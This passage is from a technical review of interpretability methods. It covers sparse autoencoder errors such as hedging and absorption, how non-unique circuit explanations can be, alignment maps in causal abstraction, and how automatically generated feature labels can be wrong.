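- When the second concept was more likely in the presence of the first (20% against 10%), the feature mixed in some of it. A strong enough L1 penalty prevented this.
- When it was less likely in the presence of the first (10% against 20%), the feature mixed in a negative amount of it, and a stronger penalty made no difference.
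- When the two were independent, the feature was correct, although the decoder's offset picked up the second concept.

SAEs with two features recovered both concepts in the two correlated cases, so the shortage of features was to blame.

To look for hedging in real models, the researchers took a trained SAE with $L$ features, added 64 new ones, and continued training. They also continued training a copy without the additions. If an old feature had been covering for a missing concept, it should give up that part of its direction once the concept has its own feature. They therefore measured

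$$h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\lVert P_{\text{new}}\,\delta_i\rVert - \lVert P_{\text{rand}}\,\delta_i\rVert\Big)$$

where $\delta_i$ is the difference between the two versions of direction $i$, $P_{\text{new}}$ projects it onto the space spanned by the new features, and $P_{\text{rand}}$ projects it onto the space spanned by 64 random directions.

On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was far worse in SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer, but the hedging score was still above zero at 65,536 features. The trend with size is more convincing than the exact score, because random directions may be too weak a baseline. Differences between two training runs probably lie mostly in directions where the activations vary a lot, and new features probably do too.

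In one example, the researchers added one feature to an SAE that had 8,192 features. The new feature came to respond to stylesheet files linked from web pages. The old feature that lost most of this direction responds to "rel", an HTML attribute that web pages use mainly to link stylesheets.

### Absorption: a parent feature with gaps

Adding a second feature removes the mixture in the dog example but allows a different error. The SAE could learn "dog" and "labrador" separately and activate both for a text about a labrador. It could also learn "dog" and "dog + labrador", and activate only "dog + labrador" for that text. Both solutions reconstruct every input perfectly, but for a labrador, the second solution uses one active feature instead of two and has an L1 penalty of 1.41 instead of 2.

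Sparsity favours the wrong dictionary here, even though the parent sometimes appears alone, because the child never does.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with four features on data from four concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one concept (the child) occurred only alongside another (the parent), the parent's feature stopped firing on inputs that contained the child, and the child's feature added both concepts' directions to the reconstruction. They named this error "feature absorption".

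The same pattern appears in a Gemma Scope SAE on Gemma-2-2B. One of its features seems to mean "starts with S", but it doesn't fire on "short". A feature for "short" fires instead. That feature's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction found by a probe, about a fifth of the main feature's similarity. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the probe direction.

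To check that the model uses this contribution, the researchers asked it for the first letter of "short" and set features to zero one at a time. Zeroing the "short" feature had by far the largest effect. When they first removed the "starts with S" component from that feature's direction, zeroing the feature had no significant effect.

#### Why a sparsity penalty favours this

In the toy data, every concept had the same strength whenever it was present. If the strengths vary independently, the SAE can't switch "dog" off completely without error, for the same reason that a single "blue square" feature would fail. An L1 penalty still rewards switching "dog" off partially.

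Suppose an input has strength $a$ for "dog" and $b$ for "labrador". If the "labrador" feature is tilted slightly towards "dog", by an amount $\varepsilon$, it supplies $\varepsilon b$ of the "dog" direction, so the strength of the "dog" feature can fall from $a$ to $a-\varepsilon b$. The reconstruction is unchanged and the penalty falls by about $\varepsilon b$. This fails only if "labrador" sometimes occurs when "dog" is absent or very weak, because a strength can't go below zero.

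In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derives a condition that any optimal dictionary must meet under an L1 penalty. If one feature fires only while another is active, the condition fails unless the two directions are identical. Separate "dog" and "labrador" features therefore can't both belong to an optimal dictionary, even if the model represents the concepts separately. The theory also predicts hedging, in which the "dog" feature of a dictionary that lacks "labrador" must include some of the "labrador" direction.

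Dorrell checked about 3,700 features of a GPT-2 SAE and found no pair that broke the condition when tested on the kind of text used for training. Some pairs did break it on French Wikipedia and computer code, which suggests that training had removed nested pairs only for text similar to the training data.

Peng and colleagues found a general feature for words starting with "a" alongside narrower ones. Their SAEs limited the number of active features but didn't penalise their total activation strength, so a high enough limit would leave little reason to turn off the general feature.

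Training can also get stuck with an absorbed concept. Tang and colleagues prove that wherever an SAE could have one feature for each group of related concepts, it could also have a separate feature for one member of a group and a main feature that doesn't fire for that member. In their example, one feature fires for border collies and another for all other dog breeds. They link such patterns to the partial minima described earlier.

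#### How common absorption is

Chanin and colleagues counted a word as absorbed if it passed all of these tests:

- A probe correctly identifies the word's first letter.
- None of the SAE's main features for that letter fires.
- Some other feature has by far the largest effect on the model's spelling of the word, and its direction is at least slightly similar to the probe's.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. Every SAE tested showed absorption, including hundreds of public ones, and larger and sparser SAEs showed more of it. The measure misses cases where the main feature fires weakly or several features together replace it, so the true rate is probably higher.

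*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports absorption rates, based on the same criterion, of 22–32% in TopK SAEs with about 65,000 features when 20 to 40 features were active. With 160 or more active, the rate was at most 2.4% in every TopK SAE tested. This fits Peng and colleagues' finding that the gaps in their "a" feature disappeared when they allowed 128 active features. Complete absorption of first letters therefore seems largely avoidable if the code is less sparse. It's less clear whether this holds for concepts such as deception, where nobody has a reliable list of the cases a feature should cover.

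Hedging and absorption pull in opposite directions as an SAE grows:

| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause | reconstruction error | pressure for sparsity |
| Concepts affected | any that are correlated | nested ones |
| Effect on the parent feature | its direction leans towards the child | it stops firing when the child is present |
| Gets worse with | fewer features | more features |

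### Too few active features

A low limit on how many features can be active causes hedging too, even if the dictionary has room for every concept. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, showed this with 50 correlated concepts in 100 dimensions, of which 11 were active on an average input. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 50 features at three levels of L0:

| L0 | Result |
|---|---|
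| 5 | every feature mixes several concepts |
| 11 | the SAE recovers all the concepts |
| 18 | many features are correct, but others are mixtures |

At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the correct directions had an error of 4.88. Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against sparsity, and the SAE with the correct directions would look much worse on such a plot.

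The proof uses a small change to a correct dictionary. Suppose concepts $i$ and $j$ are both present, with strengths $m_i$ and $m_j$, but the L0 limit allows only feature $i$ to fire. The reconstruction then leaves out concept $j$. Tilting feature $i$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ towards $j$ lowers the error on this input by about $2\varepsilon m_i m_j$. On inputs where feature $j$ also fires or concept $j$ is absent, the tilt raises the error, but only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. A small enough tilt therefore lowers the average error, so training will move away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there. In a smaller test with a true L0 of 2, SAEs that started from the correct solution drifted away from it when the limit was 1.8.

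The proof, which leaves out offsets, predicts that features will mix in a positive amount of any concept that the limit sometimes excludes. But in the experiments, where the SAEs had offsets, uncorrelated concepts did not mix, and negatively correlated ones mixed with a negative sign. An offset can account for the average amount of each concept, which may be why only the correlation mattered. The negative mixtures are especially odd to interpret. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a "French poetry" feature could contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter" just because the two rarely occur together.

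### Choosing L0 without knowing the answer

For real models, where the true L0 is unknown, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose training SAEs at several levels of L0 and comparing how much their directions overlap:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \text{average of } |\cos(d_i, d_j)| \text{ over all pairs of features}$$

When many features contain a little of the same concept, they are more similar to each other than they should be. In the test with 50 concepts, this similarity was lowest at the true L0 of 11. With only 25 features, it was lowest near an L0 of 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common concepts that were active.

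They then trained SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. The SAEs also did best near this L0 on a set of more than 100 classification tasks that let a probe use only a few features. Most of the public SAEs they checked had an L0 below 100.

This is decent evidence that many public SAEs are too sparse, but it doesn't establish 200 as the true value. On one layer of Gemma, the overlap barely changed over a wide range of values, and the researchers recommend using the overlap mainly to rule out values that are clearly too low. The measure also relies on the true directions being nearly at right angles, so if related concepts have similar directions in the model, the dictionary with the least overlap may not be the right one.

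A single L0 may not suit every feature either. At an L0 of 750, some of the Gemma features seemed purer than at 200 and others more mixed. JumpReLU SAEs, which set a separate threshold for each feature, did better than BatchTopK SAEs at high L0.

Raising L0 could also make features less reproducible, as it did in Lim and colleagues' SAEs when the number of active features was half the number of dimensions. But an L0 of 200 is less than a tenth of Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, so the same problem may not arise there.

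The direction in which the L0 limit changes during training also matters. In the 50-concept test, SAEs that started with an L0 of 20 and gradually moved down to 11 learned the correct features. SAEs that started at 2 and moved up to 11 still had many wrong features at the end. This favors starting high when the right L0 is unknown.

### What Matryoshka SAEs repair and what they make worse

The nested groups in Matryoshka SAEs discourage absorption because each must reconstruct the input on its own. Suppose the smallest group contains "dog" but not "labrador". If the "dog" feature did not fire on labradors, the group could not reconstruct any part of those inputs. In the two-concept example, its error on a labrador would be 2, compared with 1 if a pure "dog" feature fired.

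*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) summarizes benchmark results in which Matryoshka SAEs had substantially less absorption and feature splitting than other types on Gemma-2-2B. *Tree SAE* (2026) also found that they did much better than TopK SAEs on both measures. However, Matryoshka SAEs still had some absorption in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), with an average score of 0.25 on a standard benchmark and large variation.

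Sources differ on whether Matryoshka SAEs reduce reconstruction accuracy. *Attribution-Guided Distillation* describes their reconstruction as competitive, while *C²R* (2026) leaves them out of its group of methods with high reconstruction accuracy. *C²R* instead adds a loss term that encourages features to behave consistently across inputs, and reports the least absorption and splitting within that group.

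The more basic drawback is hedging. The inner groups are small SAEs, so they have too few features for the concepts in the data. If the smallest group had only one feature and training minimized only that group's error, the feature would end up at the angle calculated at the start of this section.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso try to make the two errors cancel. Hedging adds some of the child's direction to the parent feature's encoder, and absorption subtracts some. They give each nested group $m$ its own weight $\beta_m$ in the loss:

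$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_m \beta_m\big(\lVert x-\hat{x}_m\rVert^2 + \lambda S_m\big)$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the group's reconstruction and $S_m$ its sparsity penalty. In a test with one parent and three equally common children, giving the inner group a weight of 0.25 produced almost perfect features. When the children occurred in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's inputs, no single weight worked for all three. At the best compromise, the parent feature still absorbed a little of the most common child's direction and failed to respond fully to the rarest.

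On Gemma-2-2B, the researchers used five nested groups and gave each one about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger group. The resulting SAE outperformed ordinary and Matryoshka SAEs on several benchmarks and kept absorption low. Higher weights on the inner groups gave better results on one benchmark, which tests whether removing features can correct a biased classifier, and they could not fully explain why.

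### Why another random seed does not reveal these errors

These errors don't depend on an unlucky starting point. In the one-feature example, the loss has a single best direction, up to sign, so every run would find the same feature with the same amount of "labrador" mixed in. Comparing runs would therefore miss the problem, and even comparing the feature with the true concept could miss it. When the child is present in 20% of the parent's inputs, the mixed feature has a cosine of 0.97 with the parent, above the usual threshold of 0.90.

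Absorption is even harder to detect by comparing feature directions across runs. The parent feature's direction stays correct and only its encoder has gaps, so the directions from two runs could match almost perfectly even if the gaps fall on different words. Comparing when the features fire would reveal gaps that differ between runs, but not a gap that both share.

None of these studies measures how often real SAEs share such errors across seeds. The shared errors in Wang and colleagues' synthetic test are consistent with this explanation, but the test didn't identify their cause.

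Changing the SAE's size or L0 is a better check, because a hedged feature should change when the missing concept gets its own feature, as the "rel" feature did. For absorption, researchers can train a probe on labelled examples and look at the cases the probe detects but the feature misses.

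## Why several circuits can explain the same behaviour

A feature label describes what one unit responds to, while a circuit describes which parts of a network produce a behaviour and how they connect. Most circuit research uses the network's own components instead of SAE features, so it doesn't depend on the choice of dictionary. But many different circuits can pass the same tests, so circuit explanations aren't unique either.

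### How researchers find and judge a circuit

Researchers treat a language model as a graph. Its nodes are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. An edge joins two components if the earlier one's output feeds into the later one. Even a small model such as Pythia-410M has about 80,000 edges.

Suppose the behaviour is choosing a singular or plural verb. A researcher can test a proposed circuit in four steps:

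1. Pick a clean input, such as "The book on the table", and a corrupted one that calls for the other answer, "The books on the table".
2. Run the model on both and record how strongly it prefers singular verbs each time.
3. Run the clean input again, but make every edge outside the circuit carry its value from the corrupted run.
4. Check how much of the original difference survives.

The usual score is called faithfulness:

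$$\Phi = \frac{M_C(x_1)-M(x_0)}{M(x_1)-M(x_0)}$$

Here $M$ is the probability of singular verbs minus that of plural verbs, $x_1$ is the clean input and $x_0$ the corrupted one. $M_C$ is the same measure when only the circuit's edges carry clean values. A score of 1 means the circuit reproduces the whole effect. If the model barely distinguishes the two inputs, the denominator is close to zero and the score can be far off. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) describes a prompt on which the score of a 31-edge circuit differed from 1 by 0.27, while that of a larger circuit differed by about 80.

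Nobody can test every set of edges, so search methods use shortcuts. ACDC goes through the edges one by one and removes an edge if doing so changes the output by less than a threshold. EAP-IG uses gradients to estimate how much each edge matters, averages the estimates over many prompts and keeps the highest-scoring edges.

The circuit ACDC finds can depend on the order in which it tests routes through the model. Suppose routes A and B each carry enough information to produce the right verb. If ACDC tests A first, it removes A because B still works, and must then keep B. If it tests B first, it keeps A instead, and either circuit reproduces the behaviour.

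### Counting every explanation in a tiny network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines how many explanations can pass, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Its main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

Researchers have tested two strategies for explaining how a network produces a behaviour. "Where-then-what" first finds a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then works out what each part computes. "What-then-where" starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for neurons that could hold its intermediate results. For XOR, the candidate algorithm could be "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A".

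With the first strategy, the researchers found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. There are so many partly because a neuron's activation can be divided in different places. If a neuron has a value of 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when one is on and 2 when both are on, a cut between 0 and 1 makes it an OR gate and a cut between 1 and 2 makes it an AND gate.

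For the second strategy, they measured interchange intervention accuracy. This means replacing the neurons' values with those from another input, making the matching change in the algorithm, and checking how often the network and the algorithm give the same output. They tried only two algorithms, and both could be placed in the network with perfect accuracy, in 159 ways in total.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, probably because less of the network was idle, but the effect levelled off after four gates.

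These totals overstate how many truly different explanations there are. They count a working circuit with a harmless extra edge as another circuit, and the same algorithm in different neurons as a conflicting explanation. XOR also has only four input combinations, which provide very little evidence for choosing between candidates. But the two algorithms that fitted the XOR network compute different intermediate values, and the standard tests could not distinguish between them. Méloux and colleagues also report that choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one.

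They found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Those layers were again only three neurons wide, so the result is limited evidence about language models.

### Circuits that change with the prompts

An exhaustive search for circuits is impossible in a language model, but researchers can repeat an ordinary search and see whether the circuit changes. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) did this in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, using EAP-IG on GPT-2 and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges in both divided by the number in at least one.

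| How the prompts changed | Average overlap | Average share of outputs that differ from the model's |
|---|---|---|
| Redrawn at random from the same set, with repeats | 0.561 | 44% |
| Newly generated for the same task | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased | 0.799 | 15% |

An overlap of 0.561 means that two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges. On average, paraphrasing changed the circuits less than redrawing the same prompts did. The two averages aren't quite comparable, however, because the researchers did not paraphrase the verb-agreement prompts, so the paraphrasing average covers fewer tasks.

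The circuit found also depended on the search method's settings. On a task in which Llama must complete a year with a later one, six of seven configurations gave circuits with errors of 19–20%, but their overlap with a typical circuit ranged from 0.086 to 1. On another task, every configuration's circuit disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. Because those circuits fail so often, the differences between them are weak evidence about whether several good circuits exist.

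Méloux and colleagues accept that instability does not prove non-uniqueness, because it could also come from small samples or rough estimates. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 redrawn sets of prompts.

Better estimates remove part of the problem. EAP-IG moves the input gradually from corrupted to clean and averages the gradients along the way, as if each edge's value changed at a steady rate. Wu and colleagues' method, CEAP, instead weights each gradient by how much the edge's value changed in that step. When they redrew the prompts, CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and were similarly faithful.

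CEAP did not remove the differences between sentence templates. When Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 verb-agreement prompts in GPT-2, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between the groups. Wording had a much stronger effect here than in the table, perhaps because the table compares circuits averaged over whole sets of prompts, which can hide differences between individual prompts.

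A complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because there is no limit to the number of prompt templates for the task, and a model can use different circuits for different templates. Even models trained to have very few non-zero weights did this.

### Different edges, one mechanism

Two circuits with different edges might still do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a copying task. The model receives a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated words, and then A B C again, and must predict D. The rule stayed the same across five conditions, but the words came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a mixture. The researchers ran three searches per condition in each of five Pythia models and obtained 75 circuits.

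Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band. Someone comparing only the edges might conclude that the model handles rare words with a special mechanism.

To test whether edges found in only one condition were specialised for that condition's band, the researchers added them to the edges found in all five conditions. The added edges improved accuracy on the other bands by 81–97% as much as on their own, which suggests they were not specialised. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to match the full circuits almost exactly in every model except the smallest.

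A test like this is convincing only if it can also detect real differences. The researchers therefore trained small models on a task with two rules. The first token determined whether the model had to copy from the prompt or recall an answer memorised in training. Separate ablations confirmed that the rules used different components in six models.

| Task | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Benefit of condition-specific edges elsewhere |
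|---|---|---|---|
| Copying rare or common words | 0.39–0.80 | 0.37–0.76 | 81–97% |
| Copying or recalling | 0.79 | 0.21 | about −6% |

The contrast between the rows is good evidence that the copying circuits share a mechanism. The shared edges also fit a known account of copying, in which some attention heads record which token came before each position, and others use this record to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.

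A further test is weaker evidence for a particular mechanism than its success rate suggests. The researchers replaced the model's activation vector at the last token with one from a prompt in another band, and in all but the smallest model the output followed the new prompt at least 94% of the time. But they report this result for the layer where the swap worked best, which was late in each network. By that layer, the vector may mostly contain the chosen answer, and two different mechanisms could both produce the same answer in the same format.

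Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that a common way of testing circuits is too lenient. Many studies keep all the outgoing edges of any component in the circuit, including edges that the search rejected. Keeping the rejected edges raised the accuracy of the fully shared edges by 22 to 85 percentage points.

Their result doesn't overturn the finding about templates, because a new sentence structure might change how a model copies, while there is no obvious reason word frequency would. But Wu and colleagues compared templates mainly by circuit overlap, and the copying experiment shows that overlap is a poor guide to function. Repeating the transfer test across their two groups of templates would show whether the model uses two mechanisms or one mechanism with interchangeable parts.

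### What a stability certificate covers

Another response is to keep only the parts of a circuit that the search still finds when the data changes. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) does this for any search method. It deletes each example from the dataset with probability $p$, runs the search on the remaining examples, and repeats both steps 1,000 times. A component enters the circuit only if the search selects it in more than a fraction $\tau$ of the runs.

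The method comes with a guarantee that covers up to $r$ additions, deletions or replacements in the dataset, with 99.9% confidence, where

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

For image models, the default values are $p=0.6$ and $\tau=0.95$, which give $r=1$, so the guarantee covers a change to a single image. Reaching $r=59$ with the same $\tau$ would require deleting about 99% of the examples in each run, which is practical only for large datasets.

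Contrary to the theorem, a component that passes can fail on the changed dataset. Suppose the search selects a component whenever at least one of six particular images remains. With $p=0.6$, this happens in $1-0.6^6$, or 95.3%, of runs, so the component passes. Removing one of the six images from the dataset lowers this to 92.2%, so the component fails. The formula does guarantee that the search would still select the component in more than half of the runs.

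The certified circuits were also smaller. On three language tasks, they matched the accuracy of ordinary EAP-IG circuits with 38–75% fewer edges. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, they reached 95% accuracy with a third of the components, while ordinary circuits used 70% of the components and reached 83% accuracy.

In the image experiments, the researchers tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a "crocodile" circuit that output "crocodile" for every image would score 100%. On one set of difficult images, the full model classified 7% correctly and the certified circuits 94%. Circuits that differ so much from the model can't faithfully explain how it handles those images.

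A certificate also does not show that a circuit is unique. Another search method could produce a different circuit with its own certificate. If every photograph of a crocodile includes water, a component that detects water will survive any number of random deletions.

### Circuits built from SAE features

Some researchers build circuits from SAE features instead of heads and MLP blocks, hoping for nodes that are easier to interpret. The nodes then depend on the dictionary. Take the earlier example in which the activation vector $3e_1+e_2$ has two equally sparse descriptions, and suppose the next layer reads only the $e_1$ direction. To a first approximation, each feature contributes its strength times the $e_1$ part of its direction:

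| Dictionary | Feature strengths | Contributions to the output | Features in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e_1,\ e_2$ | 3, 1 | 3, 0 | one |
| $e_1+e_2,\ e_1-e_2$ | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | two |

Both circuits reproduce the same network's output exactly, and the contributions in each add up to 3. But one circuit has a single cause and the other has two.

Absorption can also make circuits differ between prompts. In the SAE where a "short" feature took the place of "starts with S", a circuit for spelling "short" would contain a different feature from a circuit for spelling most other words that begin with S, even if the model uses the same direction for all of them.

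Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that feature circuits may resolve some ambiguity, because a single head or MLP block can have several functions. They leave open whether feature circuits are any closer to unique. One test would be to build circuits for the same behaviour from SAEs trained with different seeds, then compare the directions that each circuit's features contribute together. If these directions match and only the individual features differ, the circuits may describe the same computation in different terms.

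### When the map can be anything

In the what-then-where strategy, the researcher also has to decide how an algorithm's variables may be stored. A variable could occupy a few neurons, a direction in activation space or something more complicated. Researchers express this choice as an alignment map $\varphi$, an invertible function that rewrites the activation vector in new coordinates. They assign some coordinates to each variable, replace those coordinates with values from another input, and convert back:

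$$h' = \varphi^{-1}\big(\text{swap}(\varphi(h),\ \varphi(h_{\text{other}}))\big)$$

If the network's output then changes as the algorithm predicts, researchers take this as evidence that the network implements the algorithm. Usually $\varphi$ is linear, and training finds the $\varphi$ for which the predictions are most often correct.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a restriction on $\varphi$, this evidence is worthless. Under five assumptions, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task:

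- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- Different inputs give different activation vectors in every layer.
- Every layer has some activation vector that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

An activation vector identifies its input, so a sufficiently complicated map can itself carry out the algorithm's computation and store the result in the chosen coordinates. After the swap, the inverse map can produce an activation vector that makes the network give the algorithm's answer.

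Such maps can also be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues used sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model must name the recipient. Their algorithm depends on the order of the names. Non-linear maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on Pythia models with random, untrained weights, which cannot do the task. In Pythia-410M, a complex map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, whereas the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly as the model learned the task.

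This freedom has limits. On a different task, even the non-linear maps stayed near 50% for one algorithm. On the naming task, accuracy was low when the names in the test sentences differed from those in training, so testing on new names, rather than just new sentences with the same names, would have exposed the problem.

A claim that a network implements an algorithm therefore depends partly on the kind of map allowed. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to believe the model stores the variable linearly, but they have no general rule for choosing. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some support for linear maps, noting that nobody had yet found a variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly and uses to produce its output.

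*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can also mislead researchers by joining unrelated features into something that imitates the variable they are looking for. In one example, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations, the strictest linear maps, avoided some of these errors but failed on tasks that needed a more flexible map.

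*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between a network and an algorithm under every matching intervention does not necessarily show where the network represents each variable. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that several maps can connect the same network and algorithm, and proposes comparing circuits by the information in their layers instead.

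### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues consider the view that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. Similarly, in physics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results. Defenders of patching along a learned direction, a disputed method, have made a similar argument about its usefulness.

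The physics comparison is weaker than it sounds, because those two theories agree on every experiment, while two circuits may agree only on the prompts researchers tried. In one example, Wu and colleagues used a circuit from one sentence to push the model towards plural verbs on another, but the model favoured singular verbs instead. Someone who only wants to control the model can accept any circuit that works, but has to test it on the kinds of prompt where they plan to use it.

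Claims of absence are harder to defend, because a feature missing from one workable circuit could still appear in another. This applies to the hoped-for proof that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits. A better check is to remove the circuit from the model and see whether the behaviour stops. In the copying experiment, accuracy fell to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and below half a percent for the rest, so the remaining edges contained no complete backup route. For deception, an auditor would need to repeat this check on many kinds of prompt, because a route unused on one template may be active on another.

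## How a feature gets the wrong label

A feature can have the wrong label even if it reappears in every training run and takes part in the model's computation. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a version of the usual labelling procedure that others have since adopted. They record where a feature fires in 10 million tokens of text and ask a language model to label the feature by describing 40 of those passages. A language model then uses the label to tell 100 passages where the feature fires from 100 where it doesn't, and the share it gets right is the label's detection score.

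For example, one feature fires on phrases such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back". Its label was prepositions and verbs "denoting directional movement or change", often a return or reversal. The label is probably too broad, because the examples all involve going back, but it also covers phrases such as "she walked to the door".

The detection score might not reveal this. The 100 non-firing passages are random text, and the illustration's other snippets mention frozen pizzas and a baritone. A language model could rule these out with either label, "movement" or "going back". Only passages about other kinds of movement would show which label is better. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of non-firing passages needs refinement. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the test harder by adding up to 50 passages where the feature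 does not fire but another feature with a similar direction does.

A label also depends on the examples used to write it. When Paulo and colleagues used only the examples on which the feature fired most strongly, the labels were specific and good at ruling out passages where it didn't fire, but they missed many passages where it fired weakly. Labels based on the full range of firing strengths covered more of these passages but were sometimes too vague to be useful.

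Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warned that a unit's strongest examples may not represent its usual behaviour. They asked researchers to turn their intuitions into hypotheses that a test could refute. For example, researchers could test the label "legal text" by collecting legal passages without using the feature to find them, then checking whether it fires on them.

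### One neuron, several apparent meanings

A label can also describe the dataset more than the feature. The term "interpretability illusion" comes from a 2021 study of this problem by Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues in BERT, an early language model from Google. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* found that a neuron, or a direction combining several neurons, could appear to encode one simple concept in one dataset and a different one in another, when it actually encoded something far more complex. Someone with only one of the datasets could have given that neuron or direction a simple, convincing and wrong label.

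The researchers traced the illusion partly to the datasets, which cover only narrow slices of possible English sentences, and partly to the geometry of BERT's activation space. If sentences with related meanings lie close together in that space, the ones furthest along almost any direction are likely to be neighbours with something in common. Another dataset may occupy a different region, so its sentences furthest along the same direction would have something else in common.

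SAE features should be less prone to mislabeling than random directions, because each one is inactive on most text and researchers can examine the whole range of passages on which it fires. But they can examine only passages in the text they have collected. In one SAE with about 131,000 features, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% never fired on their 10 million tokens. On text closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never fired.

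Researchers also still commonly label a feature from the ten sentences that activate it most strongly. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) calls this practice standard and compares features across four bodies of text. According to its title, choices in the labelling procedure account for most of the variation in label scores.

### High precision with low coverage

A label such as "legal text" implies that the feature should fire on all legal text and only on legal text. The label's precision is the share of firings that occur on legal text, and its coverage is the share of legal texts on which the feature fires.

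Suppose that 10,000 of a million passages are legal text. The feature fires on 2,000 of the legal passages and 105 others, so the label has 95% precision but only 20% coverage.

| | Legal text | Other text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 2,000 | 105 | 2,105 |
| Feature is silent | 8,000 | 989,895 | 997,895 |

Now run a balanced detection test with 100 firing and 100 silent passages, and assume that the language model recognises legal text perfectly. About 95 of the firing passages are legal, so it gets those right. Among silent passages, only 0.8% are legal, so it gets about 99 of those right. The detection score is

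$$\frac{0.95 + 0.992}{2} \approx 97.1\%$$

If the feature fired on all 10,000 legal passages with the same precision, the score would be 97.5%. The test therefore barely distinguishes a feature that detects all legal text from one that misses four-fifths of it.

The high score shows that a passage is very likely to be legal if the feature fires on it. An auditor using the feature to search for legal text would also need to know whether a passage is unlikely to be legal if the feature doesn't fire on it, which the score doesn't show. Testing the feature on 100 randomly chosen legal passages would expose the problem, because it would fire on only about 20 of them.

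Using a different formula on the same 200 passages wouldn't help. The F1 score combines precision and coverage into one number, where 1 is best. It is 0.33 for the full million passages but about 0.97 for the balanced sample, because the sample contains so few of the missed cases.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 scoring methods for this weakness. They took concepts that matched units in vision and language models and made each one too broad, adding random inputs until it covered twice as many. A good score should then fall. The correlation between concept and activation fell for 99.9% of units on ordinary samples, but for only 60% when half of the sample came from the strongest examples, as is common in labelling research. Balanced accuracy, which gives firing and silent inputs equal weight, fell for 54%.

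The failures were worst for units that rarely fire, and SAE training deliberately produces such features. Only five methods, including F1 and correlation on ordinary samples, passed both this test and the reverse one, in which the researchers made the concept too narrow. (Good label scores have another weakness, which is that features from untrained networks can get them too.)

### Whether features fire on similar new text

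The 20% coverage in the example could have two explanations. The feature might respond to court rulings and ignore contracts, in which case "court rulings" would be a better label. Or it might fire on some rulings and not on others that are just like them, and then no simple label would fit.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for the second kind of problem without using a label. They showed a language model 15 passages on which a feature fires and asked it to write 10 new ones with the properties those passages share. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages on which it fires.

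One test used an SAE with about a million features on Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features with a label score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they failed to activate on at least half of the new passages. Of those 82, 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less.

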